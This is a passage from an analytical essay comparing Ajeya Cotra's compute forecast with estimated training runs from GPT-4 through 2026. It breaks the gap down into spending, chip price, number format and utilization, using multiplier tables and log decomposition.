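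A gap of this size may not matter in practice. For a smaller model, *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that switching to 8 bits late in training improved the loss but brought no lasting gain on tests of ability. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) found that the gap between 4-bit and 16-bit training was smaller in a larger model, which is encouraging for using 4 bits at the frontier. But models that Nvidia trained entirely in 4 bits diverged, and it kept the last 15% of Nemotron 3 Ultra's layers in a higher-precision format.

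OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI don't appear to have disclosed the number formats of their largest runs. OpenAI almost certainly trained GPT-4 in 16 bits, because A100 chips have no circuits for 8-bit floating-point arithmetic. The H100 has them, so GPT-4.5 and Grok 4 could have been trained in either format. The runs of 2026 are more likely than not to use 8 bits, now that several developers have shown it works at scale.

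### Counting 8-bit operations

A FLOP count treats an 8-bit multiplication and a 16-bit one as equal. This does no harm when the size of the model and its training data are public, because the number of operations is the same in every format. For DeepSeek-V3:

6 × 3.7e10 × 1.48e13 ≈ 3.3e24 FLOP

Estimates from hardware can go wrong, though. DeepSeek reported about 2.66 million chip-hours of pretraining. An analyst who knew only that, and that the run was in 8 bits, might take the chip's 8-bit peak and assume the usual 40% utilization:

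2.66e6 × 3,600 × 1.98e15 × 0.40 ≈ 7.6e24 FLOP

This is 2.3 times the true count. The 16-bit peak would have given 3.8e24, which is much closer, even though the run mostly used other formats. Changing the format in the formula doubles the calculated compute without changing the model's parameter count or the amount of text it was trained on.

The same ambiguity affects much larger runs. *Slowdown After 2028*, an online essay, gives two figures for training on 100,000 H100s for three and a half months, the kind of run that may have produced Grok 3 or GPT-4.5. Assuming 40% utilization, the run comes to about 3e26 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic or about 6e26 in 8-bit, at the same cost. If 8-bit training is only 1.33 times as fast as 16-bit, as Nvidia measured on newer chips, the second figure should be about 4e26.

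If a developer uses the time saved by 8-bit operations to train a larger model or process more text, the extra operations are still real, and DeepSeek's loss comparison suggests that each is worth almost as much as a 16-bit operation. Epoch AI's study of chip prices uses bit-operations, which have the opposite fault of leaving out this gain.

Cotra had also expected the switch to 8-bit training, and allowed a factor of about 2 for it within five to ten years of 2020, as quoted by Hadshar. Developers switched near the beginning of that period, and the measured gain in speed is smaller than 2. The projected path includes little or none of this gain by 2025, so 8-bit training looks unexpected when compared with the path, even though Cotra anticipated it. If she had spread the factor of 2 evenly over ten years, the path would have included a factor of 1.4 by 2025, about as much as Nvidia measured.

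A gain from number formats would be a surprise only if it came sooner or was larger than Cotra forecast. The 4-bit format might produce such a gain, since her forecast stopped at 8 bits. By Nvidia's figures, it makes training 1.2 times as fast as the 8-bit format does, but no developer is known to have used it for a run as large as Grok 4.

### What utilization measures

Google's researchers gave utilization its usual definition in their 2022 paper on PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters:

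utilization = (tokens per second × FLOP the model needs per token) ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip)

The numerator includes only the operations that the model's design requires, about 6 per active parameter plus a small amount for attention. It excludes recalculation. Developers often discard intermediate results to save memory and recalculate them later, which can add another 2 operations per parameter and raise the total by up to a third. A second measure, hardware utilization, includes these repeated operations. PaLM's hardware utilization was 58%, but its utilization in the usual sense was 46%. Only the lower figure is comparable with Cotra's one third, because recalculating a result doesn't train the model any further.

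The amount of repeated work varies between developers. DeepSeek recalculated only a few cheap operations, so the two measures would be close for DeepSeek-V3.

Every figure in the table is a share of the chip's 16-bit peak, even for the two runs that trained in 8 bits. The DeepSeek-V3 figure is calculated from the run's operation count and chip-hours. The Llama 4 Behemoth figure is based on Meta's statement that each GPU achieved 3.9e14 FLOP/s, and it assumes the GPUs were H100s.

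| Model | Chips | Format | Utilization (16-bit peak) | Relative to one third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | V100 | 16-bit | 21% | 0.6 |
| PaLM (2022) | 6,144 TPU v4 | 16-bit | 46% | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | up to 16,384 H100 | 16-bit | 38–43% | 1.1–1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 2,048 H800 | 8-bit | 35% | 1.0 |
| Llama 4 Behemoth (2025) | 32,000 GPUs | 8-bit | 39% | 1.2 |

One-third utilization was a fair assumption in 2020. GPT-3's was considerably lower, but Google's paper gives 33% for DeepMind's Gopher and 30% for a joint Microsoft-Nvidia model, both from 2021. Utilization has since improved, though none of these runs reached the 50% that Cotra suggested in 2022.

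For calculating costs, even the recent figures may be slightly too high. Developers usually report utilization while training is running normally, but they pay for every hour. Dividing Llama 3.1's operation count by all of its reported chip-hours gives:

3.8e25 ÷ (3.1e7 × 3,600 × 9.9e14) ≈ 34%

That is almost exactly what Cotra assumed. The true figure is a few percent higher, because the count of 6 operations per parameter leaves out attention.

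The two 8-bit runs did no better than Llama 3.1 did in 16 bits. Behemoth's utilization was only 20% when measured against the 8-bit peak. Both 8-bit models are sparse, so each token uses only some of their parameters, and sparse models are harder to train efficiently. The faster format may have done little more than offset that inefficiency.

### What lowers utilization

A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so the chips must exchange results as they work. Sparse models require more of this communication, because their parameters are divided into "experts" on different chips and each token must be sent to the ones it needs. DeepSeek found that communication would take about as long as computation in DeepSeek-V3. It scheduled the two to run at the same time and limited each token to experts on four of the cluster's eight-chip servers. Even so, 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip handled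 communication, leaving their matrix circuits idle.

Hardware failures also waste training time. During 54 days of Llama 3.1's training, Meta recorded 466 interruptions, or about one every three hours, and attributed most of the unplanned ones to hardware. Meta still kept the cluster doing useful training more than 90% of the time by saving progress often and restarting automatically. At the same failure rate per chip, a cluster of 200,000 chips would have failures far more often.

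A chip also wastes time when it can do arithmetic faster than its memory can supply numbers. A commenter on *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* worked through the numbers for Nvidia's H200. Multiplying two square matrices of 16-bit numbers, with N rows each, takes 2N³ operations and moves 6N² bytes:

2N³ ÷ 6N² = N/3 operations per byte

The H200 can perform about 200 operations in the time it takes to move one byte, so it must apply each weight to at least 600 tokens at once, and in practice about 1,000, to stay busy. In a sparse model, each expert receives perhaps one token in 8 to 32, so the developer has to process 8,000 to 32,000 tokens at once for each expert to receive about 1,000. This is easy in pretraining because the text already exists and the model can process all of it in parallel. DeepSeek-V3 processed about 63 million tokens per training step.

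Reinforcement learning, the main method for training models to reason, is different because the model has to write its own training text. It attempts a problem many times, and training then reinforces the successful attempts. The model writes one token at a time, or a few if it uses a technique that guesses ahead, and the chips must reread the model's parameters at each step. DeepSeek saw the same effect when serving customers, which also requires generating text. Each expert usually had no more than 256 tokens to work on, and memory access was the bottleneck.

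The commenter estimated how much this would cost in a model with 2 trillion parameters, 250 billion of them active, running on 32 H200s. Memory would have room for about 200 attempts at once, each growing by 40 tokens a second. Generating a token takes 2 operations per active parameter:

200 × 40 × 2 × 2.5e11 = 4e15 FLOP/s

The chips could perform 3.2e16 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, so utilization is about 12%, compared with about 40% in pretraining. This estimate includes guessing ahead, without which utilization would be about 3%. The figure would differ for another model or server, and developers are trying to raise it. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that combining communication and computation more tightly nearly doubled speed in some cases of this kind, including when a few long attempts are still running after the rest have finished.

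The effect on a whole run depends on how much chip time goes to generating text. If half of it does, average utilization falls to 26%:

½ × 40% + ½ × 12% = 26%

If a tenth of it does, the average is still 37%. The commenter thought reinforcement learning might already have been catching up with pretraining in chip time in 2025. The newest reasoning models may therefore have been trained at lower utilization than Gopher or PaLM, even if their developers had become better at pretraining.

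### The multipliers relative to the projection

Dividing the estimated compute of each of the largest runs by its estimated chip-hours gives an average speed per chip. The last column compares that speed with Cotra's assumption, which is a third of the chip's 16-bit peak.

| Run | Implied FLOP/s per chip | Share of 16-bit peak | Multiplier over one third |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.0e14 (A100) | 33% | 1.0 |
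| GPT-4.5 | 3.2e14 (H100) | 32% | 1.0 |
| Grok 4 | 5.6e14 (H100) | 57% | 1.7 |
| Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 (forum estimate) | 8.0e14 (H100) | 81% | 2.4 |

The rise from 1.0 to 2.4 comes more from analysts' assumptions than from measurements. The forum estimate assumes 8-bit arithmetic at 40% of the 8-bit peak, twice the share that Meta reported for Behemoth. At Behemoth's speed per chip, the same 200,000 chips would have performed about 6e26 FLOP in three months, half the forum's 1.3e27. If Epoch AI's figures for Grok 4 are right, the run either used 8-bit arithmetic or achieved higher utilization in 16 bits than any run in the previous table. Otherwise, the compute estimate is too high or the chip-hour estimate is too low.

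In the final estimate, the format multiplier is the measured speedup over 16-bit training, and the utilization multiplier is the utilization the run would have achieved in 16 bits, divided by one third. This avoids counting the same gain twice. The estimate applies to the runs of 2025 and 2026. For GPT-4, both multipliers are close to 1.

| Factor | Low | Best guess | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number format | 1.0 (16-bit training) | 1.3 (Nvidia's 8-bit measurement) | 1.6 (well-optimized 8-bit or 4-bit training) |
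| Utilization | 0.8 (half of chip time spent generating text) | 1.1 (about 37%) | 1.4 (as high as PaLM) |
| Both together | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.2 |

The extremes are unlikely because both factors would have to be at the same end of their ranges. The best guess for the format also assumes that a gain measured on small models carries over to runs on 100,000 chips or more, where communication takes up more of the time. Behemoth is the closest to a direct test at that scale, and its combined multiplier was 1.2.

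## How does the gap divide between spending and price-performance?

The largest runs of 2025 and 2026 used more compute than Cotra projected because each dollar bought far more computation than she expected. Developers spent less than she projected, which offset part of this gain. For Grok 4, spending was about 0.6 times the projection and price-performance about 3.6 times. The spending figure is less certain, since a twofold error in the cost estimate could put it above the projection.

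### Why correcting one factor at a time fails

Suppose a forecaster expects a developer to spend $100 and get 10 FLOP per dollar, for a total of 1,000 FLOP. The developer actually spends $200 and gets 30 FLOP per dollar, for a total of 6,000. The forecaster wants to know how much of the extra 5,000 FLOP came from the higher spending.

If we correct one input at a time, the share of the gap explained by spending depends on which input we correct first. Correcting spending first raises the total from 1,000 to 2,000 FLOP, so spending explains 1,000 of the missing 5,000, or 20%. Correcting price-performance first raises the total from 1,000 to 3,000 FLOP, and correcting spending then adds the remaining 3,000, so spending explains 60%.

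The answers differ because 2,000 of the extra FLOP depend on both inputs having been too low. These FLOP are the extra $100 multiplied by the extra 20 FLOP per dollar, and they are attributed to whichever input is corrected last.

Logarithms remove the problem because they turn the product into a sum. Spending was 2 times the forecast, price-performance was 3 times, and compute was 6 times:

ln 6 = ln 2 + ln 3, or 1.79 = 0.69 + 1.10

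Doubling the spending adds 0.69 to the natural logarithm of compute whether a dollar buys 10 FLOP or 30, so the split doesn't depend on which factor is changed first. The whole gap is 1.79 on the same scale, so spending accounts for 0.69 ÷ 1.79, or 39%, of it, and price-performance accounts for the other 61%.

Energy economists use the same technique. Their standard example is the Kaya identity, which writes a country's carbon dioxide emissions as a product of four factors:

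emissions = population × GDP per person × energy per unit of GDP × emissions per unit of energy

Index decomposition divides a change in emissions among those factors. *Decomposition analysis applied to energy and emissions* counted more than 10,000 studies in the field on Google Scholar by March 2023 and traces the method's theory to the mathematics of price indices. The most popular version is the logarithmic mean Divisia index (LMDI). *The LMDI approach to decomposition analysis* (2005), a practical guide, cites a comparison by the energy economist Ang that found LMDI preferable to the alternatives. The International Energy Agency (IEA) also uses it, according to its 2019 training slides.

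This version converts the logarithms back into the original units by multiplying each one by a weight. In the example above, the weight is the change in compute divided by the change in its logarithm:

(6,000 − 1,000) ÷ 1.79 ≈ 2,790

Spending then contributes 2,790 × 0.69 ≈ 1,930 FLOP and price-performance 2,790 × 1.10 ≈ 3,070 FLOP, for a total of 5,000. Energy economists need the weights because they add results over many industries or countries. For a single training run, the weight cancels out, so the shares are still 39% for spending and 61% for price-performance.

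### When log shares mislead

Log shares are easy to read when spending and price-performance are both above projection or both below it. When one is above and the other below, one share is negative and the other exceeds 100%. It can then be arithmetically correct to say that price-performance explains 170% of the gap, but few readers will understand what that means.

The shares also become unstable when actual compute is close to the projection. Suppose spending is half the projection and price-performance is 2.2 times the projection, so compute is 1.1 times the projection. The log shares are −730% for spending and +830% for price-performance. If price-performance is 1.8 times the projection instead, compute is 0.9 times the projection, and the shares become +660% and −560%. This small change in one input reverses both signs, though the forecaster's errors are much the same in each case.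 If compute matches the projection exactly, the shares are undefined because the calculation divides by zero.

Multipliers avoid these problems. "Spending was 0.5 times the projection and price-performance was 2.2 times" is clear whatever the size of the total gap. The tables below therefore use multipliers, and give log shares only for the parts of price-performance, where these problems don't arise.

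Neither measure establishes cause. If a developer wants a fixed amount of compute and chips turn out to be cheaper than expected, it spends less. Cotra would then appear to have made two errors in opposite directions when she had made only one, about prices. This could explain some of the shortfall in spending, although developers with growing budgets seem more likely to have used cheap chips to train larger models.

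### GPT-4

The table for GPT-4 uses 2020 dollars and the rental cost of the chips. Products in this and the following tables may differ from totals in the last digit because of rounding.

| | Projected | Estimated | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 2.5e25 FLOP | 2.1e25 FLOP | 0.84 |
| Spending | $120 million | $68 million | 0.57 |
| Price-performance | 2.1e17 FLOP per dollar | 3.1e17 FLOP per dollar | 1.5 |
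| – chip price | | A100 at $1.40 an hour | 1.5 |
| – number format | 16-bit | 16-bit | 1.0 |
| – utilization | 33% | 33% | 1.0 |

GPT-4 used nearly as much compute as Cotra projected, but only because the projection's errors in spending and price-performance offset each other. Log shares are unhelpful here because they would be about +330% for spending and −230% for price-performance.

The whole price-performance gain came from using an A100 chip instead of the V100 used in Cotra's forecast. The factors in the last two rows contributed nothing, although the 33% utilization figure is based on leaked data.

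The opposite errors in spending and price-performance are also easiest to explain away for this run. If OpenAI had paid about $2.50 per A100-hour instead of $1.40, the run would have cost $142 million at the time, or $120 million in 2020 dollars. Spending would then have matched its projection exactly, and price-performance would have been slightly below its own.

### Grok 4

Grok 4 probably finished training around May 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the run took 246 million H100-hours and 5.0e26 FLOP and cost $490 million. That comes to about 1.3e18 FLOP per 2020 dollar.

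| | Projected | Estimated | Multiplier | Share of the price-performance gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 2.3e26 FLOP | 5.0e26 FLOP | 2.1 | |
| Spending | $660 million | $390 million | 0.59 | |
| Price-performance | 3.6e17 FLOP per dollar | 1.3e18 FLOP per dollar | 3.6 | 100% |
| – chip price | | H100 at $1.99 an hour | 2.1 | 58% |
| – number format | 16-bit | 8-bit (assumed) | 1.3 | 22% |
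| – utilization | 33% | 43% (16-bit equivalent) | 1.3 | 20% |

Cotra overestimated spending by a factor of 1.7 and underestimated price-performance by a factor of 3.6. These errors partly offset each other, so price-performance accounts for 170% of the total gap and spending for −70%.

A quicker comparison uses Cotra's round figures for 2025, $1 billion and 4e17 FLOP per dollar, without adjusting for inflation. It gives multipliers of 1.25 for compute, 0.5 for spending and 2.5 for price-performance. Compute looks closer to the projection mainly because the round figures describe the end of 2025, about seven months after the run probably finished. Leaving out inflation makes the price-performance gain look even smaller.

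The chip-price multiplier in the table is fairly secure, since it depends only on the H100's speed and the hourly price. The other two divide up Grok 4's speed per chip, which was 1.7 times what Cotra's assumptions would give for an H100. The figures reveal only that total, and there are several ways to divide it:

- If xAI trained in 16 bits, the format multiplier is 1.0 and the utilization multiplier is an unusually high 1.7.
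- If xAI trained in 8 bits and got the 1.33-fold speedup that Nvidia measured on smaller models, both multipliers are about 1.3. The table uses this division, since 43% is the top of the range Meta reported for Llama 3.1.
- Crediting 8-bit training with the full doubling of the chip's peak speed makes the format multiplier 2.0 and the utilization multiplier about 0.86.

An analyst could therefore use the same chip-hours and FLOP count to report either that better utilization helped Grok 4 or that worse utilization held it back.

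The factor of 1.7 for format and utilization may itself be too high. A factor of 1.4, a reasonable central guess for runs of this period, would put Grok 4 at 4.1e26 FLOP. According to an argument that circulated online, xAI used about 3e26 FLOP for pretraining and only a fifth as much for reinforcement learning, even if the two stages took similar chip time. The total would then be 3.6e26 FLOP, or 4.1e14 FLOP/s per chip. On that estimate, compute would be 1.5 times the projection and price-performance 2.6 times, and format and utilization would contribute a factor of only 1.2, the same as in Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth.

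The spending multiplier is 0.59 whichever compute figure is right. GPT-4's was almost the same, so price-performance accounts for nearly all of the change between the two runs, from slightly below the projected compute to about twice the projection. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* calls Cotra's forecasts of both factors "pretty close", but it is referring to their annual growth, whereas the multipliers here compare levels.

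### The largest run of 2026

It isn't clear which run was the largest. The forum estimate of 1.3e27 FLOP for Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 is the highest figure for a released model, but it assumes an unusually high speed per chip. If format and utilization multiplied Cotra's assumed speed by 1.4 instead of 2.4, the same 200,000 H100s would have performed 7.3e26 FLOP in three months. The largest run would then be GPT-6 Astra, at about 9e26 FLOP according to the New York Times.

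All the figures below except the FLOP counts are multiples of the projection. All the runs are priced at $2 per H100-hour. GPT-6 Astra has two columns because its cost depends on whether OpenAI used 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic. Both columns assume that the chips reached 40% of their peak in the respective format.

| | Forum estimate | Same chips at a more typical speed | GPT-6 Astra in 16 bits | GPT-6 Astra in 8 bits |
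|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 1.3e27 | 7.3e26 | 9e26 | 9e26 |
| Training compute | 2.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Spending | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| Price-performance | 4.4 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| – chip price | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| – number format | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| – utilization | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Price-performance is above the projection and spending is below it in all four columns, but the sizes of these differences vary widely. The first and last columns probably overstate price-performance, because they are based on the assumption that 8-bit training is twice as fast as 16-bit training, a gain that no developer has reported for a large run.

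The chip-price multiplier is lower than it was for Grok 4 because Cotra's projection kept rising while the table uses the same chip at about the same price. Newer chips could have raised the multiplier, but higher rents could have lowered it. At the H100's peak rent of $2.94 an hour in May 2026, price-performance would have been only 1.3 times the projection, and the 16-bit version of GPT-6 Astra would have cost 1.2 times the projected amount. This would be the first of these calculations in which spending exceeded Cotra's forecast.

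A run larger than the forum assumed could also have reached her spending projection. At $2 per H100-hour, a three-month run ending in March 2026 would have needed about 320,000 H100s to do so. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had the equivalent of 1.19 million H100s at the end of 2025 and OpenAI 1.74 million, so the run would have taken about 27% of Anthropic's computing capacity or 18% of OpenAI's. Neither share is implausible for a company's most important model. The evidence that spending was below the projection in 2026 is weak because it depends on an assumption about how many chips a developer would set aside for one run.

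### Changing one choice at a time

Grok 4 is the best run for testing how much the result depends on the method, because it has separate estimates for chip-hours, compute and cost. Each row below changes one choice and keeps the others fixed.

| Choice | Compute | Spending | Price-performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.1 | 0.59 | 3.6 |
| Amortized cost, by Epoch AI's calculation | 2.1 | 0.59 | 3.6 |
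| Amortized cost, by Cottier and colleagues' formula | 2.1 | 0.39 | 5.4 |
| Dollars of 2025, unadjusted for inflation | 2.1 | 0.74 | 2.9 |
| Release date (July 2025) instead of completion date | 1.9 | 0.53 | 3.5 |
| 8-bit operations counted at half | 1.1 | 0.59 | 1.8 |
| Cotra's $1 billion dated to the start of 2025 | 1.0 | 0.34 | 2.9 |
| Cotra's 2022 price revision as the projection | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.38 |

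#### Amortized cost

Epoch AI's amortized estimate for Grok 4 equals its rental estimate, so switching to it changes nothing. The older method of Cottier and colleagues gives a lower figure. They multiply the price of a chip by about 1.64 to include the rest of the server and by 1.23 to include the network. For an H100 bought at $30,000, that comes to:

$30,000 × 1.64 × 1.23 ≈ $60,500

By the start of 2025, H100s had been available for around two years, so the method would value each one at about $31,800 when the run began. Grok 4's 246 million chip-hours are 28,100 chip-years, and at the same depreciation rate of 0.32 a year the hardware cost is:

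28,100 × $31,800 × 0.32 ≈ $286 million

Electricity adds perhaps $40 million, based on Epoch AI's estimate that the run used 310 gigawatt-hours at 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. This brings the total to about $325 million, a third less than the rental cost.

Most of the difference comes from those two years of ageing. xAI built its cluster in 2024, when new H100s still cost nearly as much as in 2023, so its chips had probably lost less value than the formula assumes. With no ageing before the run, the formula gives about $580 million. The $490 million figure is in between and seems the more sensible choice.

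The choice of cost measure matters more for GPT-4. If we use its amortized cost of $34 million in 2020 dollars, spending would be 0.28 times the projection, and price-performance would be 3.0 times the projection instead of 1.5 times.

#### Dollars and dates

Ignoring inflation shifts the spending and price-performance multipliers by a factor of 1.25 in opposite directions. This is an error rather than a judgement call, and it makes Cotra's spending forecast look more accurate than it was.

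Using Grok 4's release date instead of its assumed completion date makes little difference because the two are only about two months apart. GPT-4 was released seven months after it was completed, and using its release date lowers its spending multiplier from 0.57 to 0.40 and its price-performance multiplier from 1.5 to 1.3. The spending multiplier falls more because Cotra projected much faster growth in spending than in price-performance.

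Dating the $1 billion to the start of 2025 has a larger effect because it raises both projected factors. The total is now 1.0, but only because two errors in Cotra's projection offset each other. Actual spending was a third of what she projected, while price-performance was nearly three times as high as she projected.

#### Counting 8-bit operations

Epoch AI counted in bit-operations in its study of chip prices. Counting the same way would cut Grok 4's compute to the equivalent of 2.5e26 16-bit operations if xAI had performed every operation in 8 bits. Spending would not change, and the price-performance multiplier would fall to 1.8.

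Halving the count to exclude the gain from switching to 8-bit arithmetic overcorrects for most purposes, but it gives a useful lower limit. Price-performance exceeds the projection even at that limit.

#### Other forecasts as the baseline

Cotra's 2022 revision gave a new number for price-performance but not for spending. The revised path implies about 2.2e27 FLOP for Grok 4, more than four times the estimate of what it used. Both factors are now below the projection, so the shortfall can again be divided into log shares, with 65% due to price-performance and 35% to spending. The revision replaced the original price-performance error with one of similar size in the opposite direction. The spending error no longer offset it, so the forecast of total compute became much worse.

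In Hadshar's comparison, the median forecasts of superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament for the end of 2024 were $35 million in spending and 7e17 FLOP per dollar, which imply a training run of about 2.5e25 FLOP. GPT-4.5 used 8.6 times that much compute. Without adjusting for inflation, its spending was 11 times the forecast and its price-performance was 0.8 times the forecast.

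On a log scale, spending accounts for 112% of the gap and price-performance for −12%, so almost the whole error was about how much a company would spend. Cotra's forecast errs in the opposite way for the same run. GPT-4.5 used 1.5 times the compute she projected for September 2024, with 0.7 times the projected spending and 2.1 times the projected price-performance.

### How an error in cost moves both factors

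No developer of these models has published its price-performance. Analysts calculate it by dividing compute by cost, so a mistake in the cost estimate affects both the spending and price-performance multipliers. If the true cost is double the estimate, correcting it doubles the spending multiplier and halves the price-performance multiplier. Their product stays the same, so the mistake can't be detected from the total.

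Underestimating the cost therefore makes spending look too low and price-performance look too high, which is the pattern in the tables above. For GPT-4, a cost error could account for the whole pattern, because total compute was so close to the projection.

If the analyst calculated both compute and spending from the wrong number of chip-hours, both are wrong by the same factor and price-performance is unaffected. If only the speed per chip is wrong, compute and price-performance are wrong and spending is unaffected. The next table applies a twofold error of each kind to Grok 4.

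| What is true instead | Compute | Spending | Price-performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The estimates are right | 2.1 | 0.59 | 3.6 |
| Each chip-hour cost $4 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Each chip-hour cost $1 | 2.1 | 0.30 | 7.2 |
| xAI used twice the chip-hours, at the same speed per chip | 4.3 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| xAI used half the chip-hours, at the same speed per chip | 1.1 | 0.30 | 3.6 |
| Each chip ran at half the speed | 1.1 | 0.59 | 1.8 |

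If the cost were $980 million instead of $490 million, both of Cotra's inputs would have been too low. The log share for spending would rise from −70% to 22%, and the log share for price-performance would fall from 170% to 78%. If the cost were $245 million, the shares would be about −160% for spending and 260% for price-performance.

Epoch AI puts the hourly price between $1.90 and $2.20 with 90% confidence, which would rule out an error as large as a doubling. That interval looks too narrow, though, since OpenAI paid more than $3 per H100-equivalent hour on average in 2024. The chip-hour estimate is a bigger concern, because Epoch AI had to assume how much xAI had scaled up its training from Grok 3.

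Spending on Grok 4 would have matched Cotra's projection if the model had cost about $825 million at the time, or 1.7 times the estimate. That could have happened if the price was $3.35 per chip-hour with the estimated number of chip-hours, or if training took 415 million chip-hours at the estimated price. An error of that size is quite possible, so spending was only somewhat more likely than not to have been below the projection.

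The conclusion about price-performance would hold even with a much larger error. Given 5.0e26 FLOP, Grok 4 would have had to cost about $1.8 billion, or more than $7 per estimated chip-hour, for its price-performance to be no better than projected. Even if the true compute was only 3.6e26 FLOP, the cost would have had to be almost $1.3 billion.

For some models, even this sort of test is impossible because the analyst derived one figure from the other. Epoch AI estimated the compute of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a smaller model that Anthropic released in 2025, from comments suggesting that it cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. The estimate ranged from 1.1e25 to 1.0e26 FLOP. Dividing that range by the cost would only return the price-performance that Epoch AI had assumed.

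The same thing happens when spending is calculated from compute. To estimate what two Chinese developers spent on their final runs, Epoch AI divided each model's FLOP count by an assumed speed per chip and multiplied the resulting chip-hours by an assumed price. The GPT-6 Astra costs above come from the same procedure, so its price-performance multipliers of 1.9 and 3.9 are assumptions about chips and prices and provide no new evidence about Cotra's forecast.

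Smaller models with published details offer a way out. Meta's figures for Llama 3.1 405B leave only the hourly price uncertain. At $2.12 an hour, the midpoint of the price range Epoch AI used for GPT-4.5, and with 2024 dollars converted to 2020 dollars:

3.8e25 ÷ (3.1e7 × $2.12) × 1.21 ≈ 7.0e17 FLOP per dollar

That is about 2.4 times what Cotra projected for the spring of 2024. The same calculation for DeepSeek-V3's pretraining gives 2.2 times the projection for late 2024. At $3 an hour, the top of the range, the ratios would still be 1.7 and 1.6.

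These two runs were far smaller than the largest of their time, and DeepSeek's H800 may not have rented for the same price as an H100. But their operation counts and chip-hours don't depend on guesses about an undisclosed cluster. Their multipliers agree well with the estimate of 2.1 for GPT-4.5, and almost all of the gain in each case comes from the price of the chip. Grok 4's multiplier of 3.6 is well above all three. Unless xAI trained much more efficiently than Meta and DeepSeek did, Grok 4's true multiplier is probably closer to 2.5 than to 3.6, and its compute closer to 1.5 times the projection than to 2.1 times.

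## Why do published assessments of the forecast disagree?

Reviewers using much the same Epoch AI data have judged Cotra's spending forecast either too high or roughly right, while the simplest comparison of growth rates makes it look far too low. Most of this disagreement depends on whether the reviewer compares levels, such as the cost of the largest run in 2025, or growth rates, such as the yearly rise in that cost. The reviews also assess different versions of the forecast and define spending differently.

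### The 2023 comparisons with superforecasters

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar put the superforecasters' answers from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament into Cotra's model. The superforecasters expected slower growth in everything except algorithms:

| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the price of compute to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
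| Time for spending on the largest run to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Time for better algorithms to halve the compute needed | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

These inputs moved the model's median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2090. The chance that a developer could afford the necessary compute by 2050 fell from 46% to 20%. Slower growth in spending contributed more to this than any other input. But the growth rates covered decades, so in 2023 the Institute could check only the levels.

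The Institute's verdict in Cotra's favour on price-performance applies only to her 2022 revision. Epoch AI's estimate for the best chip at the time was 4.2e18 FLOP per dollar, more than ten times the figure of 4e17 in her 2020 report, so her original forecast would have come last on the same test.

Hadshar herself expected Cotra to be closer on the level and growth of both spending and price-performance, and the superforecasters to be closer on algorithms. Her best guess for the largest run by 2025 was $650 million, a somewhat arbitrary midpoint between Cotra's conservative $300 million and her central $1 billion. She also lengthened the doubling time for spending to three years, or 26% growth a year. Her $650 million was closer to Grok 4's estimated $490 million than Cotra's central figure was. Her growth rate already looks too low, since spending has nearly doubled each year even on the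 slower estimates for recent years.

### The 2025 and 2026 reviews of growth rates

Later reviewers looked mainly at growth. Tom Davidson extended Cotra's model in 2023 to include AI systems that help with AI research, and John Crox updated Davidson's model in 2025 with Epoch AI's data. Crox found that effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms, was growing by a factor of about 12 a year, compared with 2.5 in the original model.

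The blogger Scott Alexander used Crox's work in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. Alexander divides the growth of physical compute among willingness to spend on chips and data centres, FLOP per dollar, and the length of training runs. Physical compute grew 3.6 times a year and algorithms improved 3.0 times a year, for a combined 10.7 times a year. He concludes that Cotra and Davidson were close on the first two factors, ignored run length, and "got killed on algorithmic progress", which they had put at 30% a year when it was 200%.

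His totals match Epoch AI's separate trends for the number of chips, the length of runs and the speed of each chip, once those are rounded:

1.7 × 1.5 × 1.4 ≈ 3.6, and 3.6 × 3.0 ≈ 10.7

The table compares these rounded trends for the three physical factors with Cotra's growth rates for the years after 2025 and gives each factor's log share of the gap.

| Factor | Cotra after 2025 | Actual growth per year | Ratio | Share of the gap |
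|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on chips | 1.41 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 13% |
| FLOP per dollar | 1.32 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 4% |
| Run length | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 27% |
| Algorithms | 1.3 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 56% |
| Effective compute | 2.4 | 10.7 | 4.4 | 100% |

Alexander is right that algorithms are the largest single error, but they make up only a little over half of the total. He says Cotra and Davidson expected growth of 3.6 times a year, which would make the physical errors look smaller. That may be a mistake, since he gives the same figure for the actual growth of physical compute. Cotra's rates after 2025 multiply to 2.4, close to the 2.5 that Crox gives for Davidson's model. But her faster path between 2020 and 2025 would give about 3.4, so Alexander may have meant those years.

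The row for run length also needs a correction. Cotra's forecast already covers run length, because she forecast the cost of a whole run and a longer run costs more. If length is counted as part of spending, actual spending grew about 2.6 times a year, well above the 1.41 she forecast, and spending's share of the gap rises to 40%. Even 2.6 may be too low, because the trend measures the number of chips rather than dollars, and newer chips cost more each.

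### How a forecast can be too high and grow too slowly

Levels and growth rates are connected by the starting point:

gap ratio at the end = gap ratio at the start × (actual growth ÷ projected growth)^years

The starting point matters when comparing spending with the forecast. Cotra expected a run costing at least $20 million by the end of 2020, but GPT-3, the leading language model of that year, cost about $4.6 million, less than a quarter of her projection. GPT-4 cost 57% of the projected amount for August 2022, and Grok 4 cost 59% of the projected amount for May 2025.

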